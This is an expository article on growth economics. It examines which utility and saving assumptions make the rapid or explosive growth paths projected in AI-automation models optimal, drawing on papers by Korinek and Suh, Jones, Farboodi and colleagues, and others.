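# Preference assumptions that make the paths in AI growth-explosion models optimal

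## What makes a growth path optimal

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output, the goods and services it produces in a year, changes over time. Output depends on labour, technology and capital, which is the stock of machines, buildings and software used in production. Capital grows only when people save, which means investing part of the year's output instead of consuming it. Output per person in rich countries has grown by roughly 2% a year over the past century. Models in which AI takes over most human work often project far faster growth, and much of that speed depends on how much the people in the model save.

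*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy in which AI becomes able to do every task people do within 20 years. After that, output grows 18% a year and doubles in just under four years. The paper's formula for saving implies that people invest 56% of output each year. Whether they would choose to save that much depends on how patient they are and how much they value extra consumption once they are rich, and the simulation makes a specific assumption about each. By contrast, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) projects growth of 15.4% a year by 2030 in its most extreme scenario, using a model that does not explicitly represent saving decisions.

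Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, posed the general problem of how much of its income a nation should save, and solved it with the calculus of variations. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, though he also worked out the case with discounting.

### Utility, curvature and discounting

A utility function, u(c), is a rule giving the value a person gets from consuming amount c in a year. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Curvature, written η (eta), measures how quickly its value drops: it is the percentage fall in the value of an extra unit of consumption when consumption rises 1%. Most growth models use isoelastic utility, also called CRRA (constant relative risk aversion), which has the same curvature at every consumption level:

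u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or u(c) = log c when η = 1.

With this function, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c^η. If a person spends all their income and it doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before when η is 1, a quarter as much when η is 2, and a sixteenth when η is 4. Thirteen years of growth at 18% raise income about tenfold, which changes these fractions to a tenth, a hundredth and a ten-thousandth. Thirteen years at 2% raise income by only 30%, and the fractions are 0.77, 0.60 and 0.36. The choice of η can therefore decide the result in a model of very fast growth, even if it hardly matters in a model of ordinary growth.

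Utility also has an upper limit when curvature is above 1. With η = 2 the formula reduces to −1/c, so raising consumption from one unit to two adds 0.5 to utility, and raising it from two units to infinity adds another 0.5.

The discount rate, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which the weight on future utility falls. Korinek and Suh set it at 4%, which gives utility 17 years from now about half the weight of utility today. Discounting applies even when consumption is constant, whereas curvature affects saving only when consumption is rising or falling.

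The elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), 1/η, measures how strongly consumption growth responds to the interest rate. Some authors write θ, γ or σ instead of η for curvature, and Korinek and Suh at one point call η itself the EIS, although they use it as curvature throughout.

### The Euler equation

Suppose a household consumes one unit less this year, invests it at interest rate r, and consumes the proceeds next year, leaving consumption in every other year unchanged. This lowers its utility this year by u′(c₀), the value of one unit at this year's consumption. Next year it consumes 1 + r more units, each worth u′(c₁), and it divides that gain by 1 + ρ to discount it.

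If the gain is larger than the cost, the household should save more. Doing so makes consumption scarcer now and more plentiful next year, which raises u′(c₀) and lowers u′(c₁) until the two sides meet. If the gain is smaller than the cost, the household should do the reverse. On an optimal path no such swap helps, so

u′(c₀) = u′(c₁) × (1 + r) / (1 + ρ).

Isoelastic utility turns this into (c₁/c₀)^η = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ). Shrink the gap between the two dates from a year to an instant, and the result is the Euler equation:

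consumption growth = (r − ρ) / η.

In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, a unit of capital yields 50% a year and loses 10% to depreciation, so the net return r is 40%. With ρ at 4% and η at 2, consumption grows at (40 − 4)/2 = 18%. Growth at that rate lowers the value of an extra unit of consumption by 36% a year, and discounting lowers it by another 4%, so the 40% return exactly offsets both. If consumption grew at only 10%, savers would require a return of 24%, and since they would earn 40%, they would save more. At 30% growth they would require 64% and would save less.

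The calculation also works in reverse, which makes it useful for checking forecasts. Anyone who projects 18% growth with a 40% return on capital and a 4% discount rate, and who believes people would choose that path, is implicitly assuming η = 2. For a projection in which growth stays at 18% forever, η must also stay constant as people get richer.

### The transversality condition

The Euler equation determines how fast consumption should grow but not its starting level, so infinitely many paths satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) shows this with a simple economy in which output is proportional to capital.

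Korinek and Suh's numbers illustrate how growth paths differ with the starting level of consumption. Suppose 100 units of capital earn 40 a year after depreciation, ignoring the small contribution of human labour. If people begin by consuming 22 a year, capital and consumption can both grow at 18% a year indefinitely. If they begin at 30 and raise consumption by 18% a year, the capital runs out after about six years. If they begin at 10 and raise consumption at the same rate, capital growth speeds up towards 40% a year, and at every date people consume less than half of what they could have. The Euler equation holds throughout this last path, so comparing one year with the next does not reveal the waste.

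The transversality condition rules that path out. It requires that an optimal path does not pile up valuable wealth that is never consumed. Formally, the capital stock multiplied by the discounted value of a unit of consumption must shrink towards zero as time goes on:

e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t) × K_t → 0.

On the path that starts at 22, the value of a unit of capital times the number of units falls at 22% a year. On the path that starts at 10, the value of each unit falls at 40% a year, but the number of units eventually grows at the same rate, so the product does not approach zero.

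A path that passes both tests is optimal if the problem is concave, which roughly means that extra units of consumption or capital never become more valuable as they accumulate. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) states this result for a general saving problem. Concavity matters for AI models because an economy in which output improves technology can have increasing returns, and a path could then pass both tests without being optimal.

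### An economy where machines build machines

Machines today need workers, so adding machines to a fixed workforce yields less and less extra output, and the return on capital falls. Once the return reaches ρ, the Euler equation gives zero growth, and only new technology can restart growth. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the production function of this industrial economy as Y = A F(K, L), where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. If AI systems and robots can do any human job, the function becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is machine labour. People can build more M just as they build more K, so no input in fixed supply limits output.

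As machines multiply, human labour becomes a negligible share of the total and the distinction between K and M stops mattering. What remains is the fully automated, or AK, economy:

Y = AK.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, A is 0.5, so 100 machines can build 50 more in a year, while 10 wear out. If people use 56% of that capacity to build machines and the rest to make consumer goods, they add 28 machines and finish the year with 118. Even if the workforce stays the same size, the thousandth machine is as productive as the first, so the return on saving never falls.

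How much people want the extra output changes along the path. The table below keeps Korinek and Suh's technology and discount rate and varies only the curvature, η. They use η = 2, and the other two rows apply their formulas to different values.

| Curvature (η) | Value of an extra dollar once income has doubled | Growth a year | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 36% | 92% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 18% | 56% |
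| 4 | 1/16 | 9% | 38% |

A saving rate of 56% is above the usual historical range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some countries, including China, have reached 40 to 45%. The comparison somewhat overstates the sacrifice in the model, because 20 of the 56 points only replace machines that wear out, and people still consume 44% of a very large output. The same entry also calculates saving rates for an AK economy with a 5% return, using the preferences chosen by three climate economists. William Nordhaus's values imply saving 40% of output, William Cline's 67% and Nicholas Stern's 98%. Nordhaus and Stern both used η = 1, so the gap between their saving rates comes entirely from their discount rates, which were 3% for Nordhaus and 0.1% for Stern.

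All of these calculations treat consumption as a single good. If people can spend extra income on new kinds of goods, the value of each additional dollar may fall more slowly as they get richer.

### Types of growth path

On a balanced growth path, output, capital and consumption all grow at the same constant rate. Korinek and Suh's economy settles onto such a path at 18% a year. Growth is explosive if output grows faster than about 30% a year, whether or not the path is balanced. The 18% path is therefore not explosive, while the path in the first row of the table is both balanced and explosive.

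Growth is accelerating when the growth rate rises without bound while output stays finite at every date. The AK economy grows this way when A keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek imagine robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

A finite-time singularity is a path on which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose the growth rate starts at 2% a year and rises in proportion to output. Output first doubles after 25 years, when growth has reached 4%. The next doubling takes 12.5 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 50 years in total, and output becomes infinite at year 50.

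*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a singularity requires gains to compound infinitely many times within a finite interval. If each round of improvement takes a fixed length of time, even a quantity that grows as a tower of exponents (2, then 2², then 2 to the power of 2²) is finite at every date. This matters for judging preferences because an economy that accelerates without a singularity always has a later date to save for, while one that reaches a singularity has no dates after it.

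Infinite output is presumably physically impossible. In an earlier and longer version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020) therefore treat both kinds of runaway path as ones an economy might resemble for a while, until land, energy or some other limit slows it.

### Feasible, equilibrium and optimal paths

A path is feasible if technology and the existing capital stock allow it, regardless of preferences. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, any growth rate up to 40% is feasible, because the economy would grow at 40% if nobody consumed anything.

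A market equilibrium is the path that results when each household and firm does the best it can for itself at prices that balance supply and demand. An optimal path is the feasible path that gives people the highest discounted utility. Economists usually find it by imagining a planner who controls the whole economy. The two paths coincide when markets have no imperfections, which Korinek and Suh assume. The same Euler equation then describes both what savers would do and what would be best for them.

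This link breaks for research because a firm pays the full cost of its discoveries, while competitors and later researchers get part of the benefit. Suppose investment earns 10% for the investor and 20% for the economy. With ρ at 4% and η at 2, private savers choose 3% growth, while a planner with the same preferences would choose 8%. Slow growth in such a market is therefore weak evidence about whether people would welcome faster growth.

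Data can spill over in the same way. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates the data that trains AI, and every producer can use that data for free. No firm counts the value of its data to other firms. In a simplified version with a fixed amount of capital, the market almost always allocates it inefficiently. When tasks are hard to substitute, a planner would at first send more capital to the tasks with the least data, accepting lower output now to clear a bottleneck sooner.

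In a version of their model where capital can grow, Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can become infinite in finite time along a path that is optimal for a household that takes wages and interest rates as given. The result leaves open whether a planner who accounted for the data spillovers would choose the same path.

Markets can also fail to deliver growth that is technologically possible. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which an innovator earns profits only until someone else develops a better process. If innovations kept coming faster, each would be profitable for less and less time, and firms would stop paying for them. Growth could then stay moderate even after AI had automated all research, and even if every household were willing to save for faster growth.

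## Does the model assume a saving rate or derive one?

A projection can be checked against people's preferences only if preferences are part of the model. In growth models they usually enter through the saving rate, so the first step is to find out where that rate comes from.

Many authors simply choose it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, assesses whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, and gives the standard equation for reinvestment:

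change in capital per year = sY − δK.

Under the Solow rule, the modeller picks a value for s, the share of output that people invest, without using a utility function. Davidson adds that s may depend on many other factors in more sophisticated models. If s is derived from a utility function, it is the share of output not consumed on the optimal path, and it can change from year to year.

Davidson's main argument concerns returns rather than saving. For most of the past 10,000 years, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as output rose. AI systems that substitute for workers could restore it, because people can use output to build more of them. Davidson assumes that people would keep investing in these systems.

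### What follows from a fixed saving rate

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on a simple version with no technological progress. The workforce includes AI workers, and people divide their investment between building more of these and building ordinary capital. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

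They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a rough figure for how much computation the human brain performs. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough, about what Western countries have saved in the past. They also consider the possibility that the brain performs ten times as much computation, in which case an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest their entire output. If hardware became ten times cheaper instead, a saving rate of 4% would be enough.

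At the 20% threshold, each dollar invested adds about $1.50 to yearly output. Nothing in the model explains why people would invest a fifth of their income at that return, rather than half or a twentieth. Any constant saving rate s between 0 and 1 gives a feasible path, since people can consume the rest, but that path need not be optimal. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this gap and note that AI could raise saving, by making investment more productive and moving wealth towards people who save a lot, or lower it, because people who expect to be richer want to consume some of their future wealth early.

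Another of their calculations leaves out saving. Under a middling assumption about how easily one task can replace another, output rises a hundredfold if AI takes over 90% of tasks and people have unlimited machines for those tasks. They point out that if AI contributes only nine times the previous input on each task, output rises at most tenfold, even with full automation. How many machines people have depends on how much they have saved.

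A fixed saving rate proves more when the result holds for every positive value of it. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a clean example. The proof is the work of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which Jones had asked to repair an argument in a 2019 paper on AI and growth that he co-wrote. Output depends on technology A, capital K and a constant workforce L:

Y = A^ε K^α L^(1−α).

The exponent α is the share of production tasks that machines do, and ε measures how strongly technology raises output. New technology depends on capital, with an exponent β equal to the share of research tasks that machines do, and on existing technology, with an exponent φ. People save a constant share of output. Output becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

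[ε / (1−α)] × [β / (1−φ)] > 1.

The left bracket is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital, and the right bracket is the percentage by which a 1% increase in capital eventually raises technology. When their product is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the one before. With α, β and φ all equal to one half, this condition reduces to ε > 1/2.

Neither the saving rate nor depreciation appears in the condition for a singularity. If people save 1% of output instead of 30%, the singularity is delayed but not prevented. However, the proof requires them to keep saving that share until the singularity, however rich they become.

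Korinek and Suh reach the same condition, with ε equal to 1, for an economy in which AI automates research. They too hold the saving rate constant for this result, although they derive it from utility in their main simulations. They also simulate automated research with optimal saving, and the singularity arrives shortly after year 10 there. Because one paper can contain both kinds of result, the table below sorts results rather than papers.

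| Result | How saving is set | Utility function | Type of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Fixed share of output, in the standard equation | None | Growth above 30% a year and rising |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, AI workers | Fixed share; 20% is enough | None | Balanced growth above 30% a year |
| Jones | Fixed share | None | Finite-time singularity |
| Korinek and Suh, automated research theorem | Fixed share | None | Finite-time singularity |
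| Korinek and Suh, main simulations | Derived | Isoelastic, η = 2 | Balanced growth at 18% a year after full automation |
| Farboodi and colleagues, Lemma A.4 | Any path that stays above a positive floor | None | Finite-time singularity |
| Farboodi and colleagues, Proposition 7 | Derived | Isoelastic | Finite-time singularity |

GATE, a simulation model that the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025, also derives investment from a utility function.

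### Where the saving rate matters less

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as weak links, so total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task. In their simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. The explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last tasks that depend on people.

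For a given state of technology, then, no amount of saving could produce a singularity earlier in their economy, because output would stay finite even with unlimited machines on every other task. Investment can bring the date forward only through research that automates the remaining tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces this loop from ideas to productivity, output, research spending and back to ideas. Coey suggests adding AI workers to the model as a separate stock with its own investment, which could ease the bottleneck of slow-growing human labour and would add another investment rate for the modeller to assume or derive.

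William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) has a different source of runaway growth. As Farboodi and colleagues describe the model, the productivity of capital grows at a constant exponential rate regardless of what anyone chooses, and machines readily replace workers. If people invest a fixed share s of output, then once labour contributes little, capital grows at roughly s times its productivity, minus depreciation. Each doubling of productivity then roughly doubles the growth rate, so growth accelerates without a singularity. A lower saving rate delays the acceleration but doesn't stop it.

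### A saving floor is enough for a singularity

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, the productivity of machines depends on what people do, because production generates the data that trains AI. They state in Lemma A.4 that, when all tasks are alike, output becomes infinite at a finite date if the saving rate stays above some positive floor from some date onwards. The rate can vary above that floor for any reason.

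Let D be the stock of data. A machine produces D^b units of output a year, where b is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data adds less output than the last. Each unit of output adds one unit of data.

1. People produce some output every year even without machines, and this output generates data. D therefore grows without limit, and machines become ever more productive. At some date the yearly investment per machine, at least s × D^b, exceeds the share δ that wears out, and from then on capital always grows.

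2. Compare this economy with a poorer one that has no workers and saves exactly the floor rate s, starting from the same data and capital. More data speeds up the growth of capital, and more capital speeds up the growth of data, so the actual economy never falls behind the poorer one. If the poorer economy reaches infinite output at a finite date, the actual one does so no later.

3. In the poorer economy each unit of output adds one unit of data and s units of capital, minus wear. Wear becomes negligible compared with investment as machines get more productive. Capital therefore ends up at least as large as some fixed fraction ω of the data stock, with ω a little below s.

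4. Output is D^b × K, so it is at least ω × D^(1+b). Since output is also the yearly increase in data, data grows at a rate of at least ω × D^b, which rises as D rises. If that guaranteed rate has reached g, the singularity is at most 1/(b × g) years away.

With g at 5% and b at 0.5, the limit is 40 years. If b is only 0.2, extra data helps much less and the limit is 100 years. A lower floor reduces ω, and therefore g, in about the same proportion, so a floor of 1% instead of 20% makes the longest possible wait from a given stock of data about 20 times as long.

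The question about preferences is therefore whether people's saving rate stays above a minimum. Farboodi and colleagues prove that it settles at a positive level for a household with isoelastic utility, but other utility functions have to be checked separately.

The singularity can still occur if the saving rate falls, because the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the saving rate falls by c% whenever the data stock grows by 1%, the same algebra shows that the growth rate of data is proportional to D^(b−c), which still rises with D as long as c is smaller than b. With b at 0.2, output would still become infinite if people halved their saving rate every time the data stock grew a hundredfold, but not if they halved it every time the stock grew tenfold.

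### Results that hold for almost any utility function

Korinek and Suh's Proposition 5 puts limits on the path without assuming a particular curvature for the utility function. It applies to any smooth, concave utility function that is time-separable, meaning that consumption in one year does not affect the value of consumption in another. It also requires that people have not already built up too much capital, which holds if the return on capital, before depreciation, is at least ρ + δ, or 14% in their calibration.

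In the lower bound, capital stays at its starting level while automation advances. In the upper bound, capital jumps immediately to the level where its return has fallen to 14%, beyond which savers would rather consume. The curvature of utility affects how fast people move from the lower path towards the upper one. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values, with the starting point in the first row.

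| Share of tasks automated | Output, lower to upper bound | Wage, lower to upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.1 to 2.2 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 to 7.2 | 0.6 to 4.2 |
| 90% | 2.8 to 26 | 0.5 to 14 |
| 99% | 2.8 to 2,400 | 0.5 to 1,100 |
| 100% | 2.8 to infinite | 0.5 |

The bounds are tight at first and very wide by the time machines can do 90% of tasks. Part of the width comes from ignoring how long it takes to save enough capital, since the upper bound at 90% requires 19 times the starting capital stock.

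The proof also has a weakness, because it relies on the Euler equation alone, which does not determine the starting level of consumption. A household with very high curvature that expects to become much richer could raise its consumption at once and run down its capital for a while, which would take the economy below the lower bound. A household with low curvature could save more ahead of automation and take the economy above the upper bound. The argument is secure if people expect the current level of automation to last, and less so if they expect full automation.

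At full automation, the bounds barely constrain output. The return on capital stays at 40% a year after depreciation and never falls to the 4% at which people would stop adding to their capital, so the upper bound is infinite. The lower bound is still 2.8, about 30% above output's initial level. An economy that never grows again and one that grows at nearly 40% a year are both consistent with these bounds, so the output forecast depends entirely on preferences.

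The wage is exactly 0.5, a fall of 64% from the start. When machines can do every task, a worker earns what one machine produces, which is 0.5 units a year. Saving more adds machines without changing what each one produces, so the wage falls to this level whatever people save. This result assumes that technology stays fixed. In Korinek and Suh's version with automated research, technology improves without limit and the value of a worker's output rises with it.

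If automation never finishes, saving matters for wages again. Korinek and Suh study an economy in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and they hold the saving rate at its long-run level. Wages keep growing if that percentage is below the economy's long-run growth rate, (A − ρ − δ)/η, which is 18% in their calibration. If the share shrinks by 12% a year and η is 2, wages eventually grow by 12% a year. If η is 4 instead, the long-run growth rate drops to 9%, saving no longer keeps up with automation, and wages fall to 0.5 and stay there.

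An input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, changes which preference matters, because the return on capital then falls as machines multiply, until growth stops. Korinek and Suh show that if automation approaches completion, capital settles where its return before depreciation equals ρ + δ, and the wage settles at the same value, 0.14 in their calibration. The discount rate affects this end point, and more patient people finish with more capital and lower wages. Curvature affects only how long the economy takes to get there.

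## Testing constant growth: the utility function it requires

When a model derives saving from a utility function, projecting constant growth tightly restricts that function. In Korinek and Suh's economy, for example, the interest rate stays at 40% and consumption grows at 18% a year after full automation, however rich people become. Only one family of utility functions makes people choose such a path from every starting level of consumption.

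### Why constant growth needs constant curvature

Curvature can differ between a poor person and a rich one, so for a general utility function it depends on consumption:

η(c) = −c × u″(c) / u′(c).

Here u″(c) is the rate at which u′(c), the value of an extra unit, changes as consumption rises. The Euler equation keeps its form, and Korinek and Suh write it this way before they choose a particular utility function:

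consumption growth = (r − ρ) / η(c).

Suppose the interest rate r is constant and above ρ, and suppose the optimal path has consumption growing at a constant rate g.

1. Rearranging the Euler equation gives η(c) = (r − ρ)/g. Nothing on the right-hand side changes over time, so people must have the same curvature at every date.

2. Consumption that grows at a constant rate passes through every level above its starting point. Curvature must therefore equal one number, η, at all of those levels. If growth is to be constant from any starting point, however low, curvature must equal η at every level of consumption.

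3. Constant curvature means that the slope of log u′ against log c is −η. Integrating gives u′(c) = B × c^(−η), where B is a positive constant.

4. Integrating once more gives u(c) = B × c^(1−η)/(1−η) + D, or B × log c + D when η is 1.

This is isoelastic utility, apart from the constants B and D. B sets the units of utility and D sets its zero point. Neither affects which growth path people prefer, but D matters if the choice affects whether people survive. Conversely, with isoelastic utility and a constant interest rate, people always choose a constant growth rate of consumption.

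Korinek and Suh's projection therefore requires curvature to be 2 at today's consumption, at ten times today's and at a million times today's. If curvature rose from 2 today to 3 at ten times today's consumption, growth would slow from 18% to 12% by then. The requirement of constant curvature depends on a constant interest rate. If the rate were rising, constant growth would need rising curvature.

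Acemoglu (2016), in *Economic Growth Lectures 5 and 6*, gives a weaker condition that more utility functions satisfy. If growth only has to approach a constant rate, rather than be constant from the start, it is enough for the curvature of utility to approach a constant as consumption rises. Curvature at low consumption then affects growth in the early years but not the long-run rate.

### A subsistence minimum passes in the limit

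Stone-Geary utility, named after the economists Richard Stone and Roy Geary, adds a minimum m that people need before consumption has any value to them:

u(c) = (c − m)^(1−η∞) / (1 − η∞).

The utility function's curvature is η∞ × c/(c − m). This is very high when consumption, c, is barely above the minimum, m, and falls towards η∞ as people get richer. The table shows what people would choose in the fully automated economy if η∞ were 2, with Korinek and Suh's technology and discount rate and no income from human labour.

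| Consumption, as a multiple of the minimum | Curvature | Consumption growth a year | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10 | 3.6% | 31% |
| 2 | 4 | 9% | 43% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 16.2% | 54% |
| 100 | 2.02 | 17.8% | 56% |

Consumption above the minimum, c − m, grows at exactly 18% from the first day. Total consumption grows more slowly because the minimum doesn't grow. Its growth rate more than quadruples in the roughly 20 years between the first and third rows, although technology and the interest rate never change. A projection in which growth speeds up for two decades and then levels off is therefore consistent with unchanging preferences.

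A consumption minimum also makes some starting points unsustainable. At a 40% net return, people need capital worth 2.5 years of minimum consumption to stay at the minimum. With less, their capital runs out even if they consume only the minimum. Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2026), in *An Arbitrarily Precise Global Closed Form Approximation for the Neoclassical Growth Model*, proves the corresponding result for an economy where the return on capital falls as capital accumulates.

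### Exponential utility fails

The same paper uses exponential utility, also called CARA (constant absolute risk aversion):

u(c) = −e^(−γc) / γ.

The parameter γ here is different from curvature, although some papers use the same letter for both. It measures how much the value of an extra unit falls when consumption rises by one more unit, rather than by 1%. The curvature of exponential utility is γ × c, so it doubles every time consumption doubles. The Euler equation becomes

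yearly increase in consumption, in units = (r − ρ) / γ.

Roulleau-Pasdeloup points out that an economy with these preferences has no balanced growth path. In that model, growth ends anyway because the return on capital falls to the discount rate. In an AK economy the return never falls, so consumption rises forever, but by the same number of units each year, and its percentage growth rate shrinks towards zero.

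In the next table, both types of household start with a consumption of 1 and γ is 2, so they also start with the same curvature and the same 18% growth.

| Years after the start | Consumption, isoelastic utility (η = 2) | Consumption, exponential utility | Growth a year, exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 6 | 2.8 | 6.4% |
| 50 | 8,100 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 66 million | 19 | 0.9% |

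The two households' small choices in year 0 are indistinguishable. Fifty years later, the household with exponential utility is ten times as rich as it was in year 0, while the other is 8,100 times as rich. The household with exponential utility is then growing at roughly the rate that rich countries have grown over the past century, in an economy that could grow at 40%. Its saving rate falls from 45% towards 20%, the rate that is just enough to replace worn-out machines.

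### Adding work and leisure

So far, utility has depended only on consumption. If people also choose their hours of work, h, constant growth restricts how consumption and hours enter utility together. On an optimal path, the consumption that an hour's wage buys must be worth as much to people as the hour of leisure they give up to earn it.

Suppose that utility is the enjoyment of consumption minus the burden of work, and that wages grow 2% a year. If people kept their hours constant, consumption would also grow 2% a year. If η were 2, an extra unit of consumption would then lose 4% of its value each year, while an hour's pay would buy only 2% more units. Work would become less worthwhile, and people would cut their hours. The two effects cancel only if η is 1.

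King, Plosser and Rebelo (1988) identified the wider set of utility functions that keeps hours constant. For η other than 1 it is

u(c, h) = [c × v(h)]^(1−η) / (1 − η),

and for η = 1 it is log c + log v(h). The function v falls as hours rise, so work takes away a percentage of the value of consumption rather than a fixed amount of utility. The burden of an hour then grows in proportion to consumption. Since wages do too, people have no reason to change their hours, whatever η is.

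*Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) shows, however, that hours worked have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year in a broad set of countries, or by about half over 150 years. In the United States, average hours per person of working age were flat after the Second World War, but only because more people took jobs while each worker's hours kept falling.

Boppart and Krusell therefore ask which utility functions would make people choose constant growth in consumption together with a constant percentage fall in hours. They find that the only change needed is to replace v(h) with

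v(h × c^(ν/(1−ν))),

where ν is a constant below 1. Setting it at zero restores King, Plosser and Rebelo's version. If productivity grows 2% a year and ν is 0.2, hours fall 0.4% a year and consumption grows 1.6%. The fall in hours exactly offsets the rise in c^(ν/(1−ν)), so the quantity inside v stays fixed.

Their proof has the same structure as the argument for consumption alone. They show that curvature with respect to consumption can depend only on the quantity inside v, which is fixed on a balanced path, so curvature is constant there too. They then integrate twice and use the choice of hours to rule out every form but one. With falling hours, utility must therefore still have constant curvature along the path, but curvature can vary when the economy is away from the path, for instance in a recession.

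A more familiar member of this wider set is the utility function that the labour economist Thomas MaCurdy proposed in 1981, which adds a power function of consumption to a power function of hours. If η is 2 and a 1% rise in wages raises hours by 0.5% when the marginal utility of consumption is held fixed, then with wages growing 2% a year, people cut their hours by 0.5% a year and consumption grows 1.5% a year. This decline in hours is close to the historical one.

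All of these results assume that people work and that wages keep growing. In Korinek and Suh's economy after full automation, the wage stays at 0.5 while consumption grows 18% a year, so the utility of an hour's pay falls 36% a year. With MaCurdy's function and the numbers above, people would halve their hours about every four years. If even the first hour of work is unpleasant, they would at some date stop working altogether.

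From then on, h is zero and utility depends only on consumption. Constant growth still requires utility to have constant curvature in consumption, but the restriction on how consumption and leisure combine no longer applies because nobody is choosing between them. Korinek and Suh leave out this choice by giving everyone a fixed amount of work. This assumption has almost no effect on output once labour's share is negligible.

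The restriction could apply again if people decided to keep some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh discuss these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, and show that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. People would then still choose how much to work as their wages rose, so constant growth would again require one of the utility functions that Boppart and Krusell describe.

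### Is constant curvature a good approximation?

Economists use isoelastic utility mainly because it fits balanced growth. Acemoglu describes these functions as useful "precisely because they imply constant intertemporal elasticity of substitution". AI models use them too. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) studies how households save while they wait for AI to arrive at an unknown date. It applies the same constant curvature before and after the arrival, although productivity grows at a different rate afterwards. When a model like this produces steady growth, that result depends partly on the preferences it assumes.

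The best argument for assuming constant curvature is historical. Boppart and Krusell show that in the United States, the ratios of consumption and capital to output have been fairly stable since about 1930, and that output growth has been steady for much longer. If consumption per person grows at 2% a year for 150 years, it rises about 20-fold, and steady growth over such a range is at least compatible with roughly constant curvature.

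That evidence covers much less ground than the projection does. An economy growing at 18% goes through a 20-fold rise in 17 years, and everything after that depends on how people value consumption at levels that no country has reached. The historical test is also weak within its range. In the standard growth model, technology determines the long-run growth rate, and the interest rate adjusts to it:

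r = ρ + η × g.

Acemoglu derives this for an economy where new technology makes workers more productive at a constant rate g. Suppose g is 2%, ρ is 4%, and curvature rises from 2 to 3 as people get richer. Growth eventually returns to 2%, and the interest rate rises from 8% to 10%. A change of that size is easy to miss among the other things that affect interest rates. In the AK economy, technology instead fixes the interest rate at 40%, so the same change in curvature reduces growth from 18% to 12%. A mistake about curvature that would hardly show up in historical growth rates therefore cuts projected growth by a third.

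The error from assuming constant curvature depends on how quickly curvature changes. Suppose it starts at 2 and rises by 0.23 with every tenfold increase in consumption. After 20 years, growth is 15.4% instead of 18%, and consumption is 28 times its starting level instead of 37 times, so constant curvature is a reasonable approximation for a two-decade forecast. After a century, growth is down to 10.8%, and consumption has risen 700,000-fold, which leaves it at about a hundredth of the level the constant-curvature formula predicts.

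The approximation is poor even over short periods if people can become satisfied. Suppose the value of extra consumption falls linearly as consumption rises, reaches zero at some level, and stays there. Curvature then becomes infinite as consumption approaches that level. With Korinek and Suh's interest and discount rates, people would close 99% of the gap to that level in 13 years, and growth would stop soon afterwards.

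Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, uses satiation to argue that output could even fall. AI might move income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners of capital who already have nearly everything they want. This argument depends on how income is divided between people, which a model with a single representative household cannot capture.

### Growth and saving in Korinek and Suh's economy

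If curvature is constant, the fully automated economy's long-run growth rate is, as before,

growth = (A − δ − ρ) / η.

Capital grows at the rate sA − δ. Setting this equal to the growth rate and solving for s gives

saving rate = (A − ρ − δ + ηδ) / (Aη).

The table uses their values of A = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.04. Its last column shows how much people consume in the first year if they start on the long-run path with 100 units of capital.

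| Curvature (η) | Growth a year | Share of output saved | Consumption in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 92% | 4 |
| 1.2 | 30% | 80% | 10 |
| 2 | 18% | 56% | 22 |
| 4 | 9% | 38% | 31 |
| 10 | 3.6% | 27% | 36 |
| 18 | 2% | 24% | 38 |

Households in the first row start with the same capital stock as those in the third but initially consume less than a fifth as much, and they take nine and a half years to catch up. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how much they value the later consumption, and η measures how much they do.

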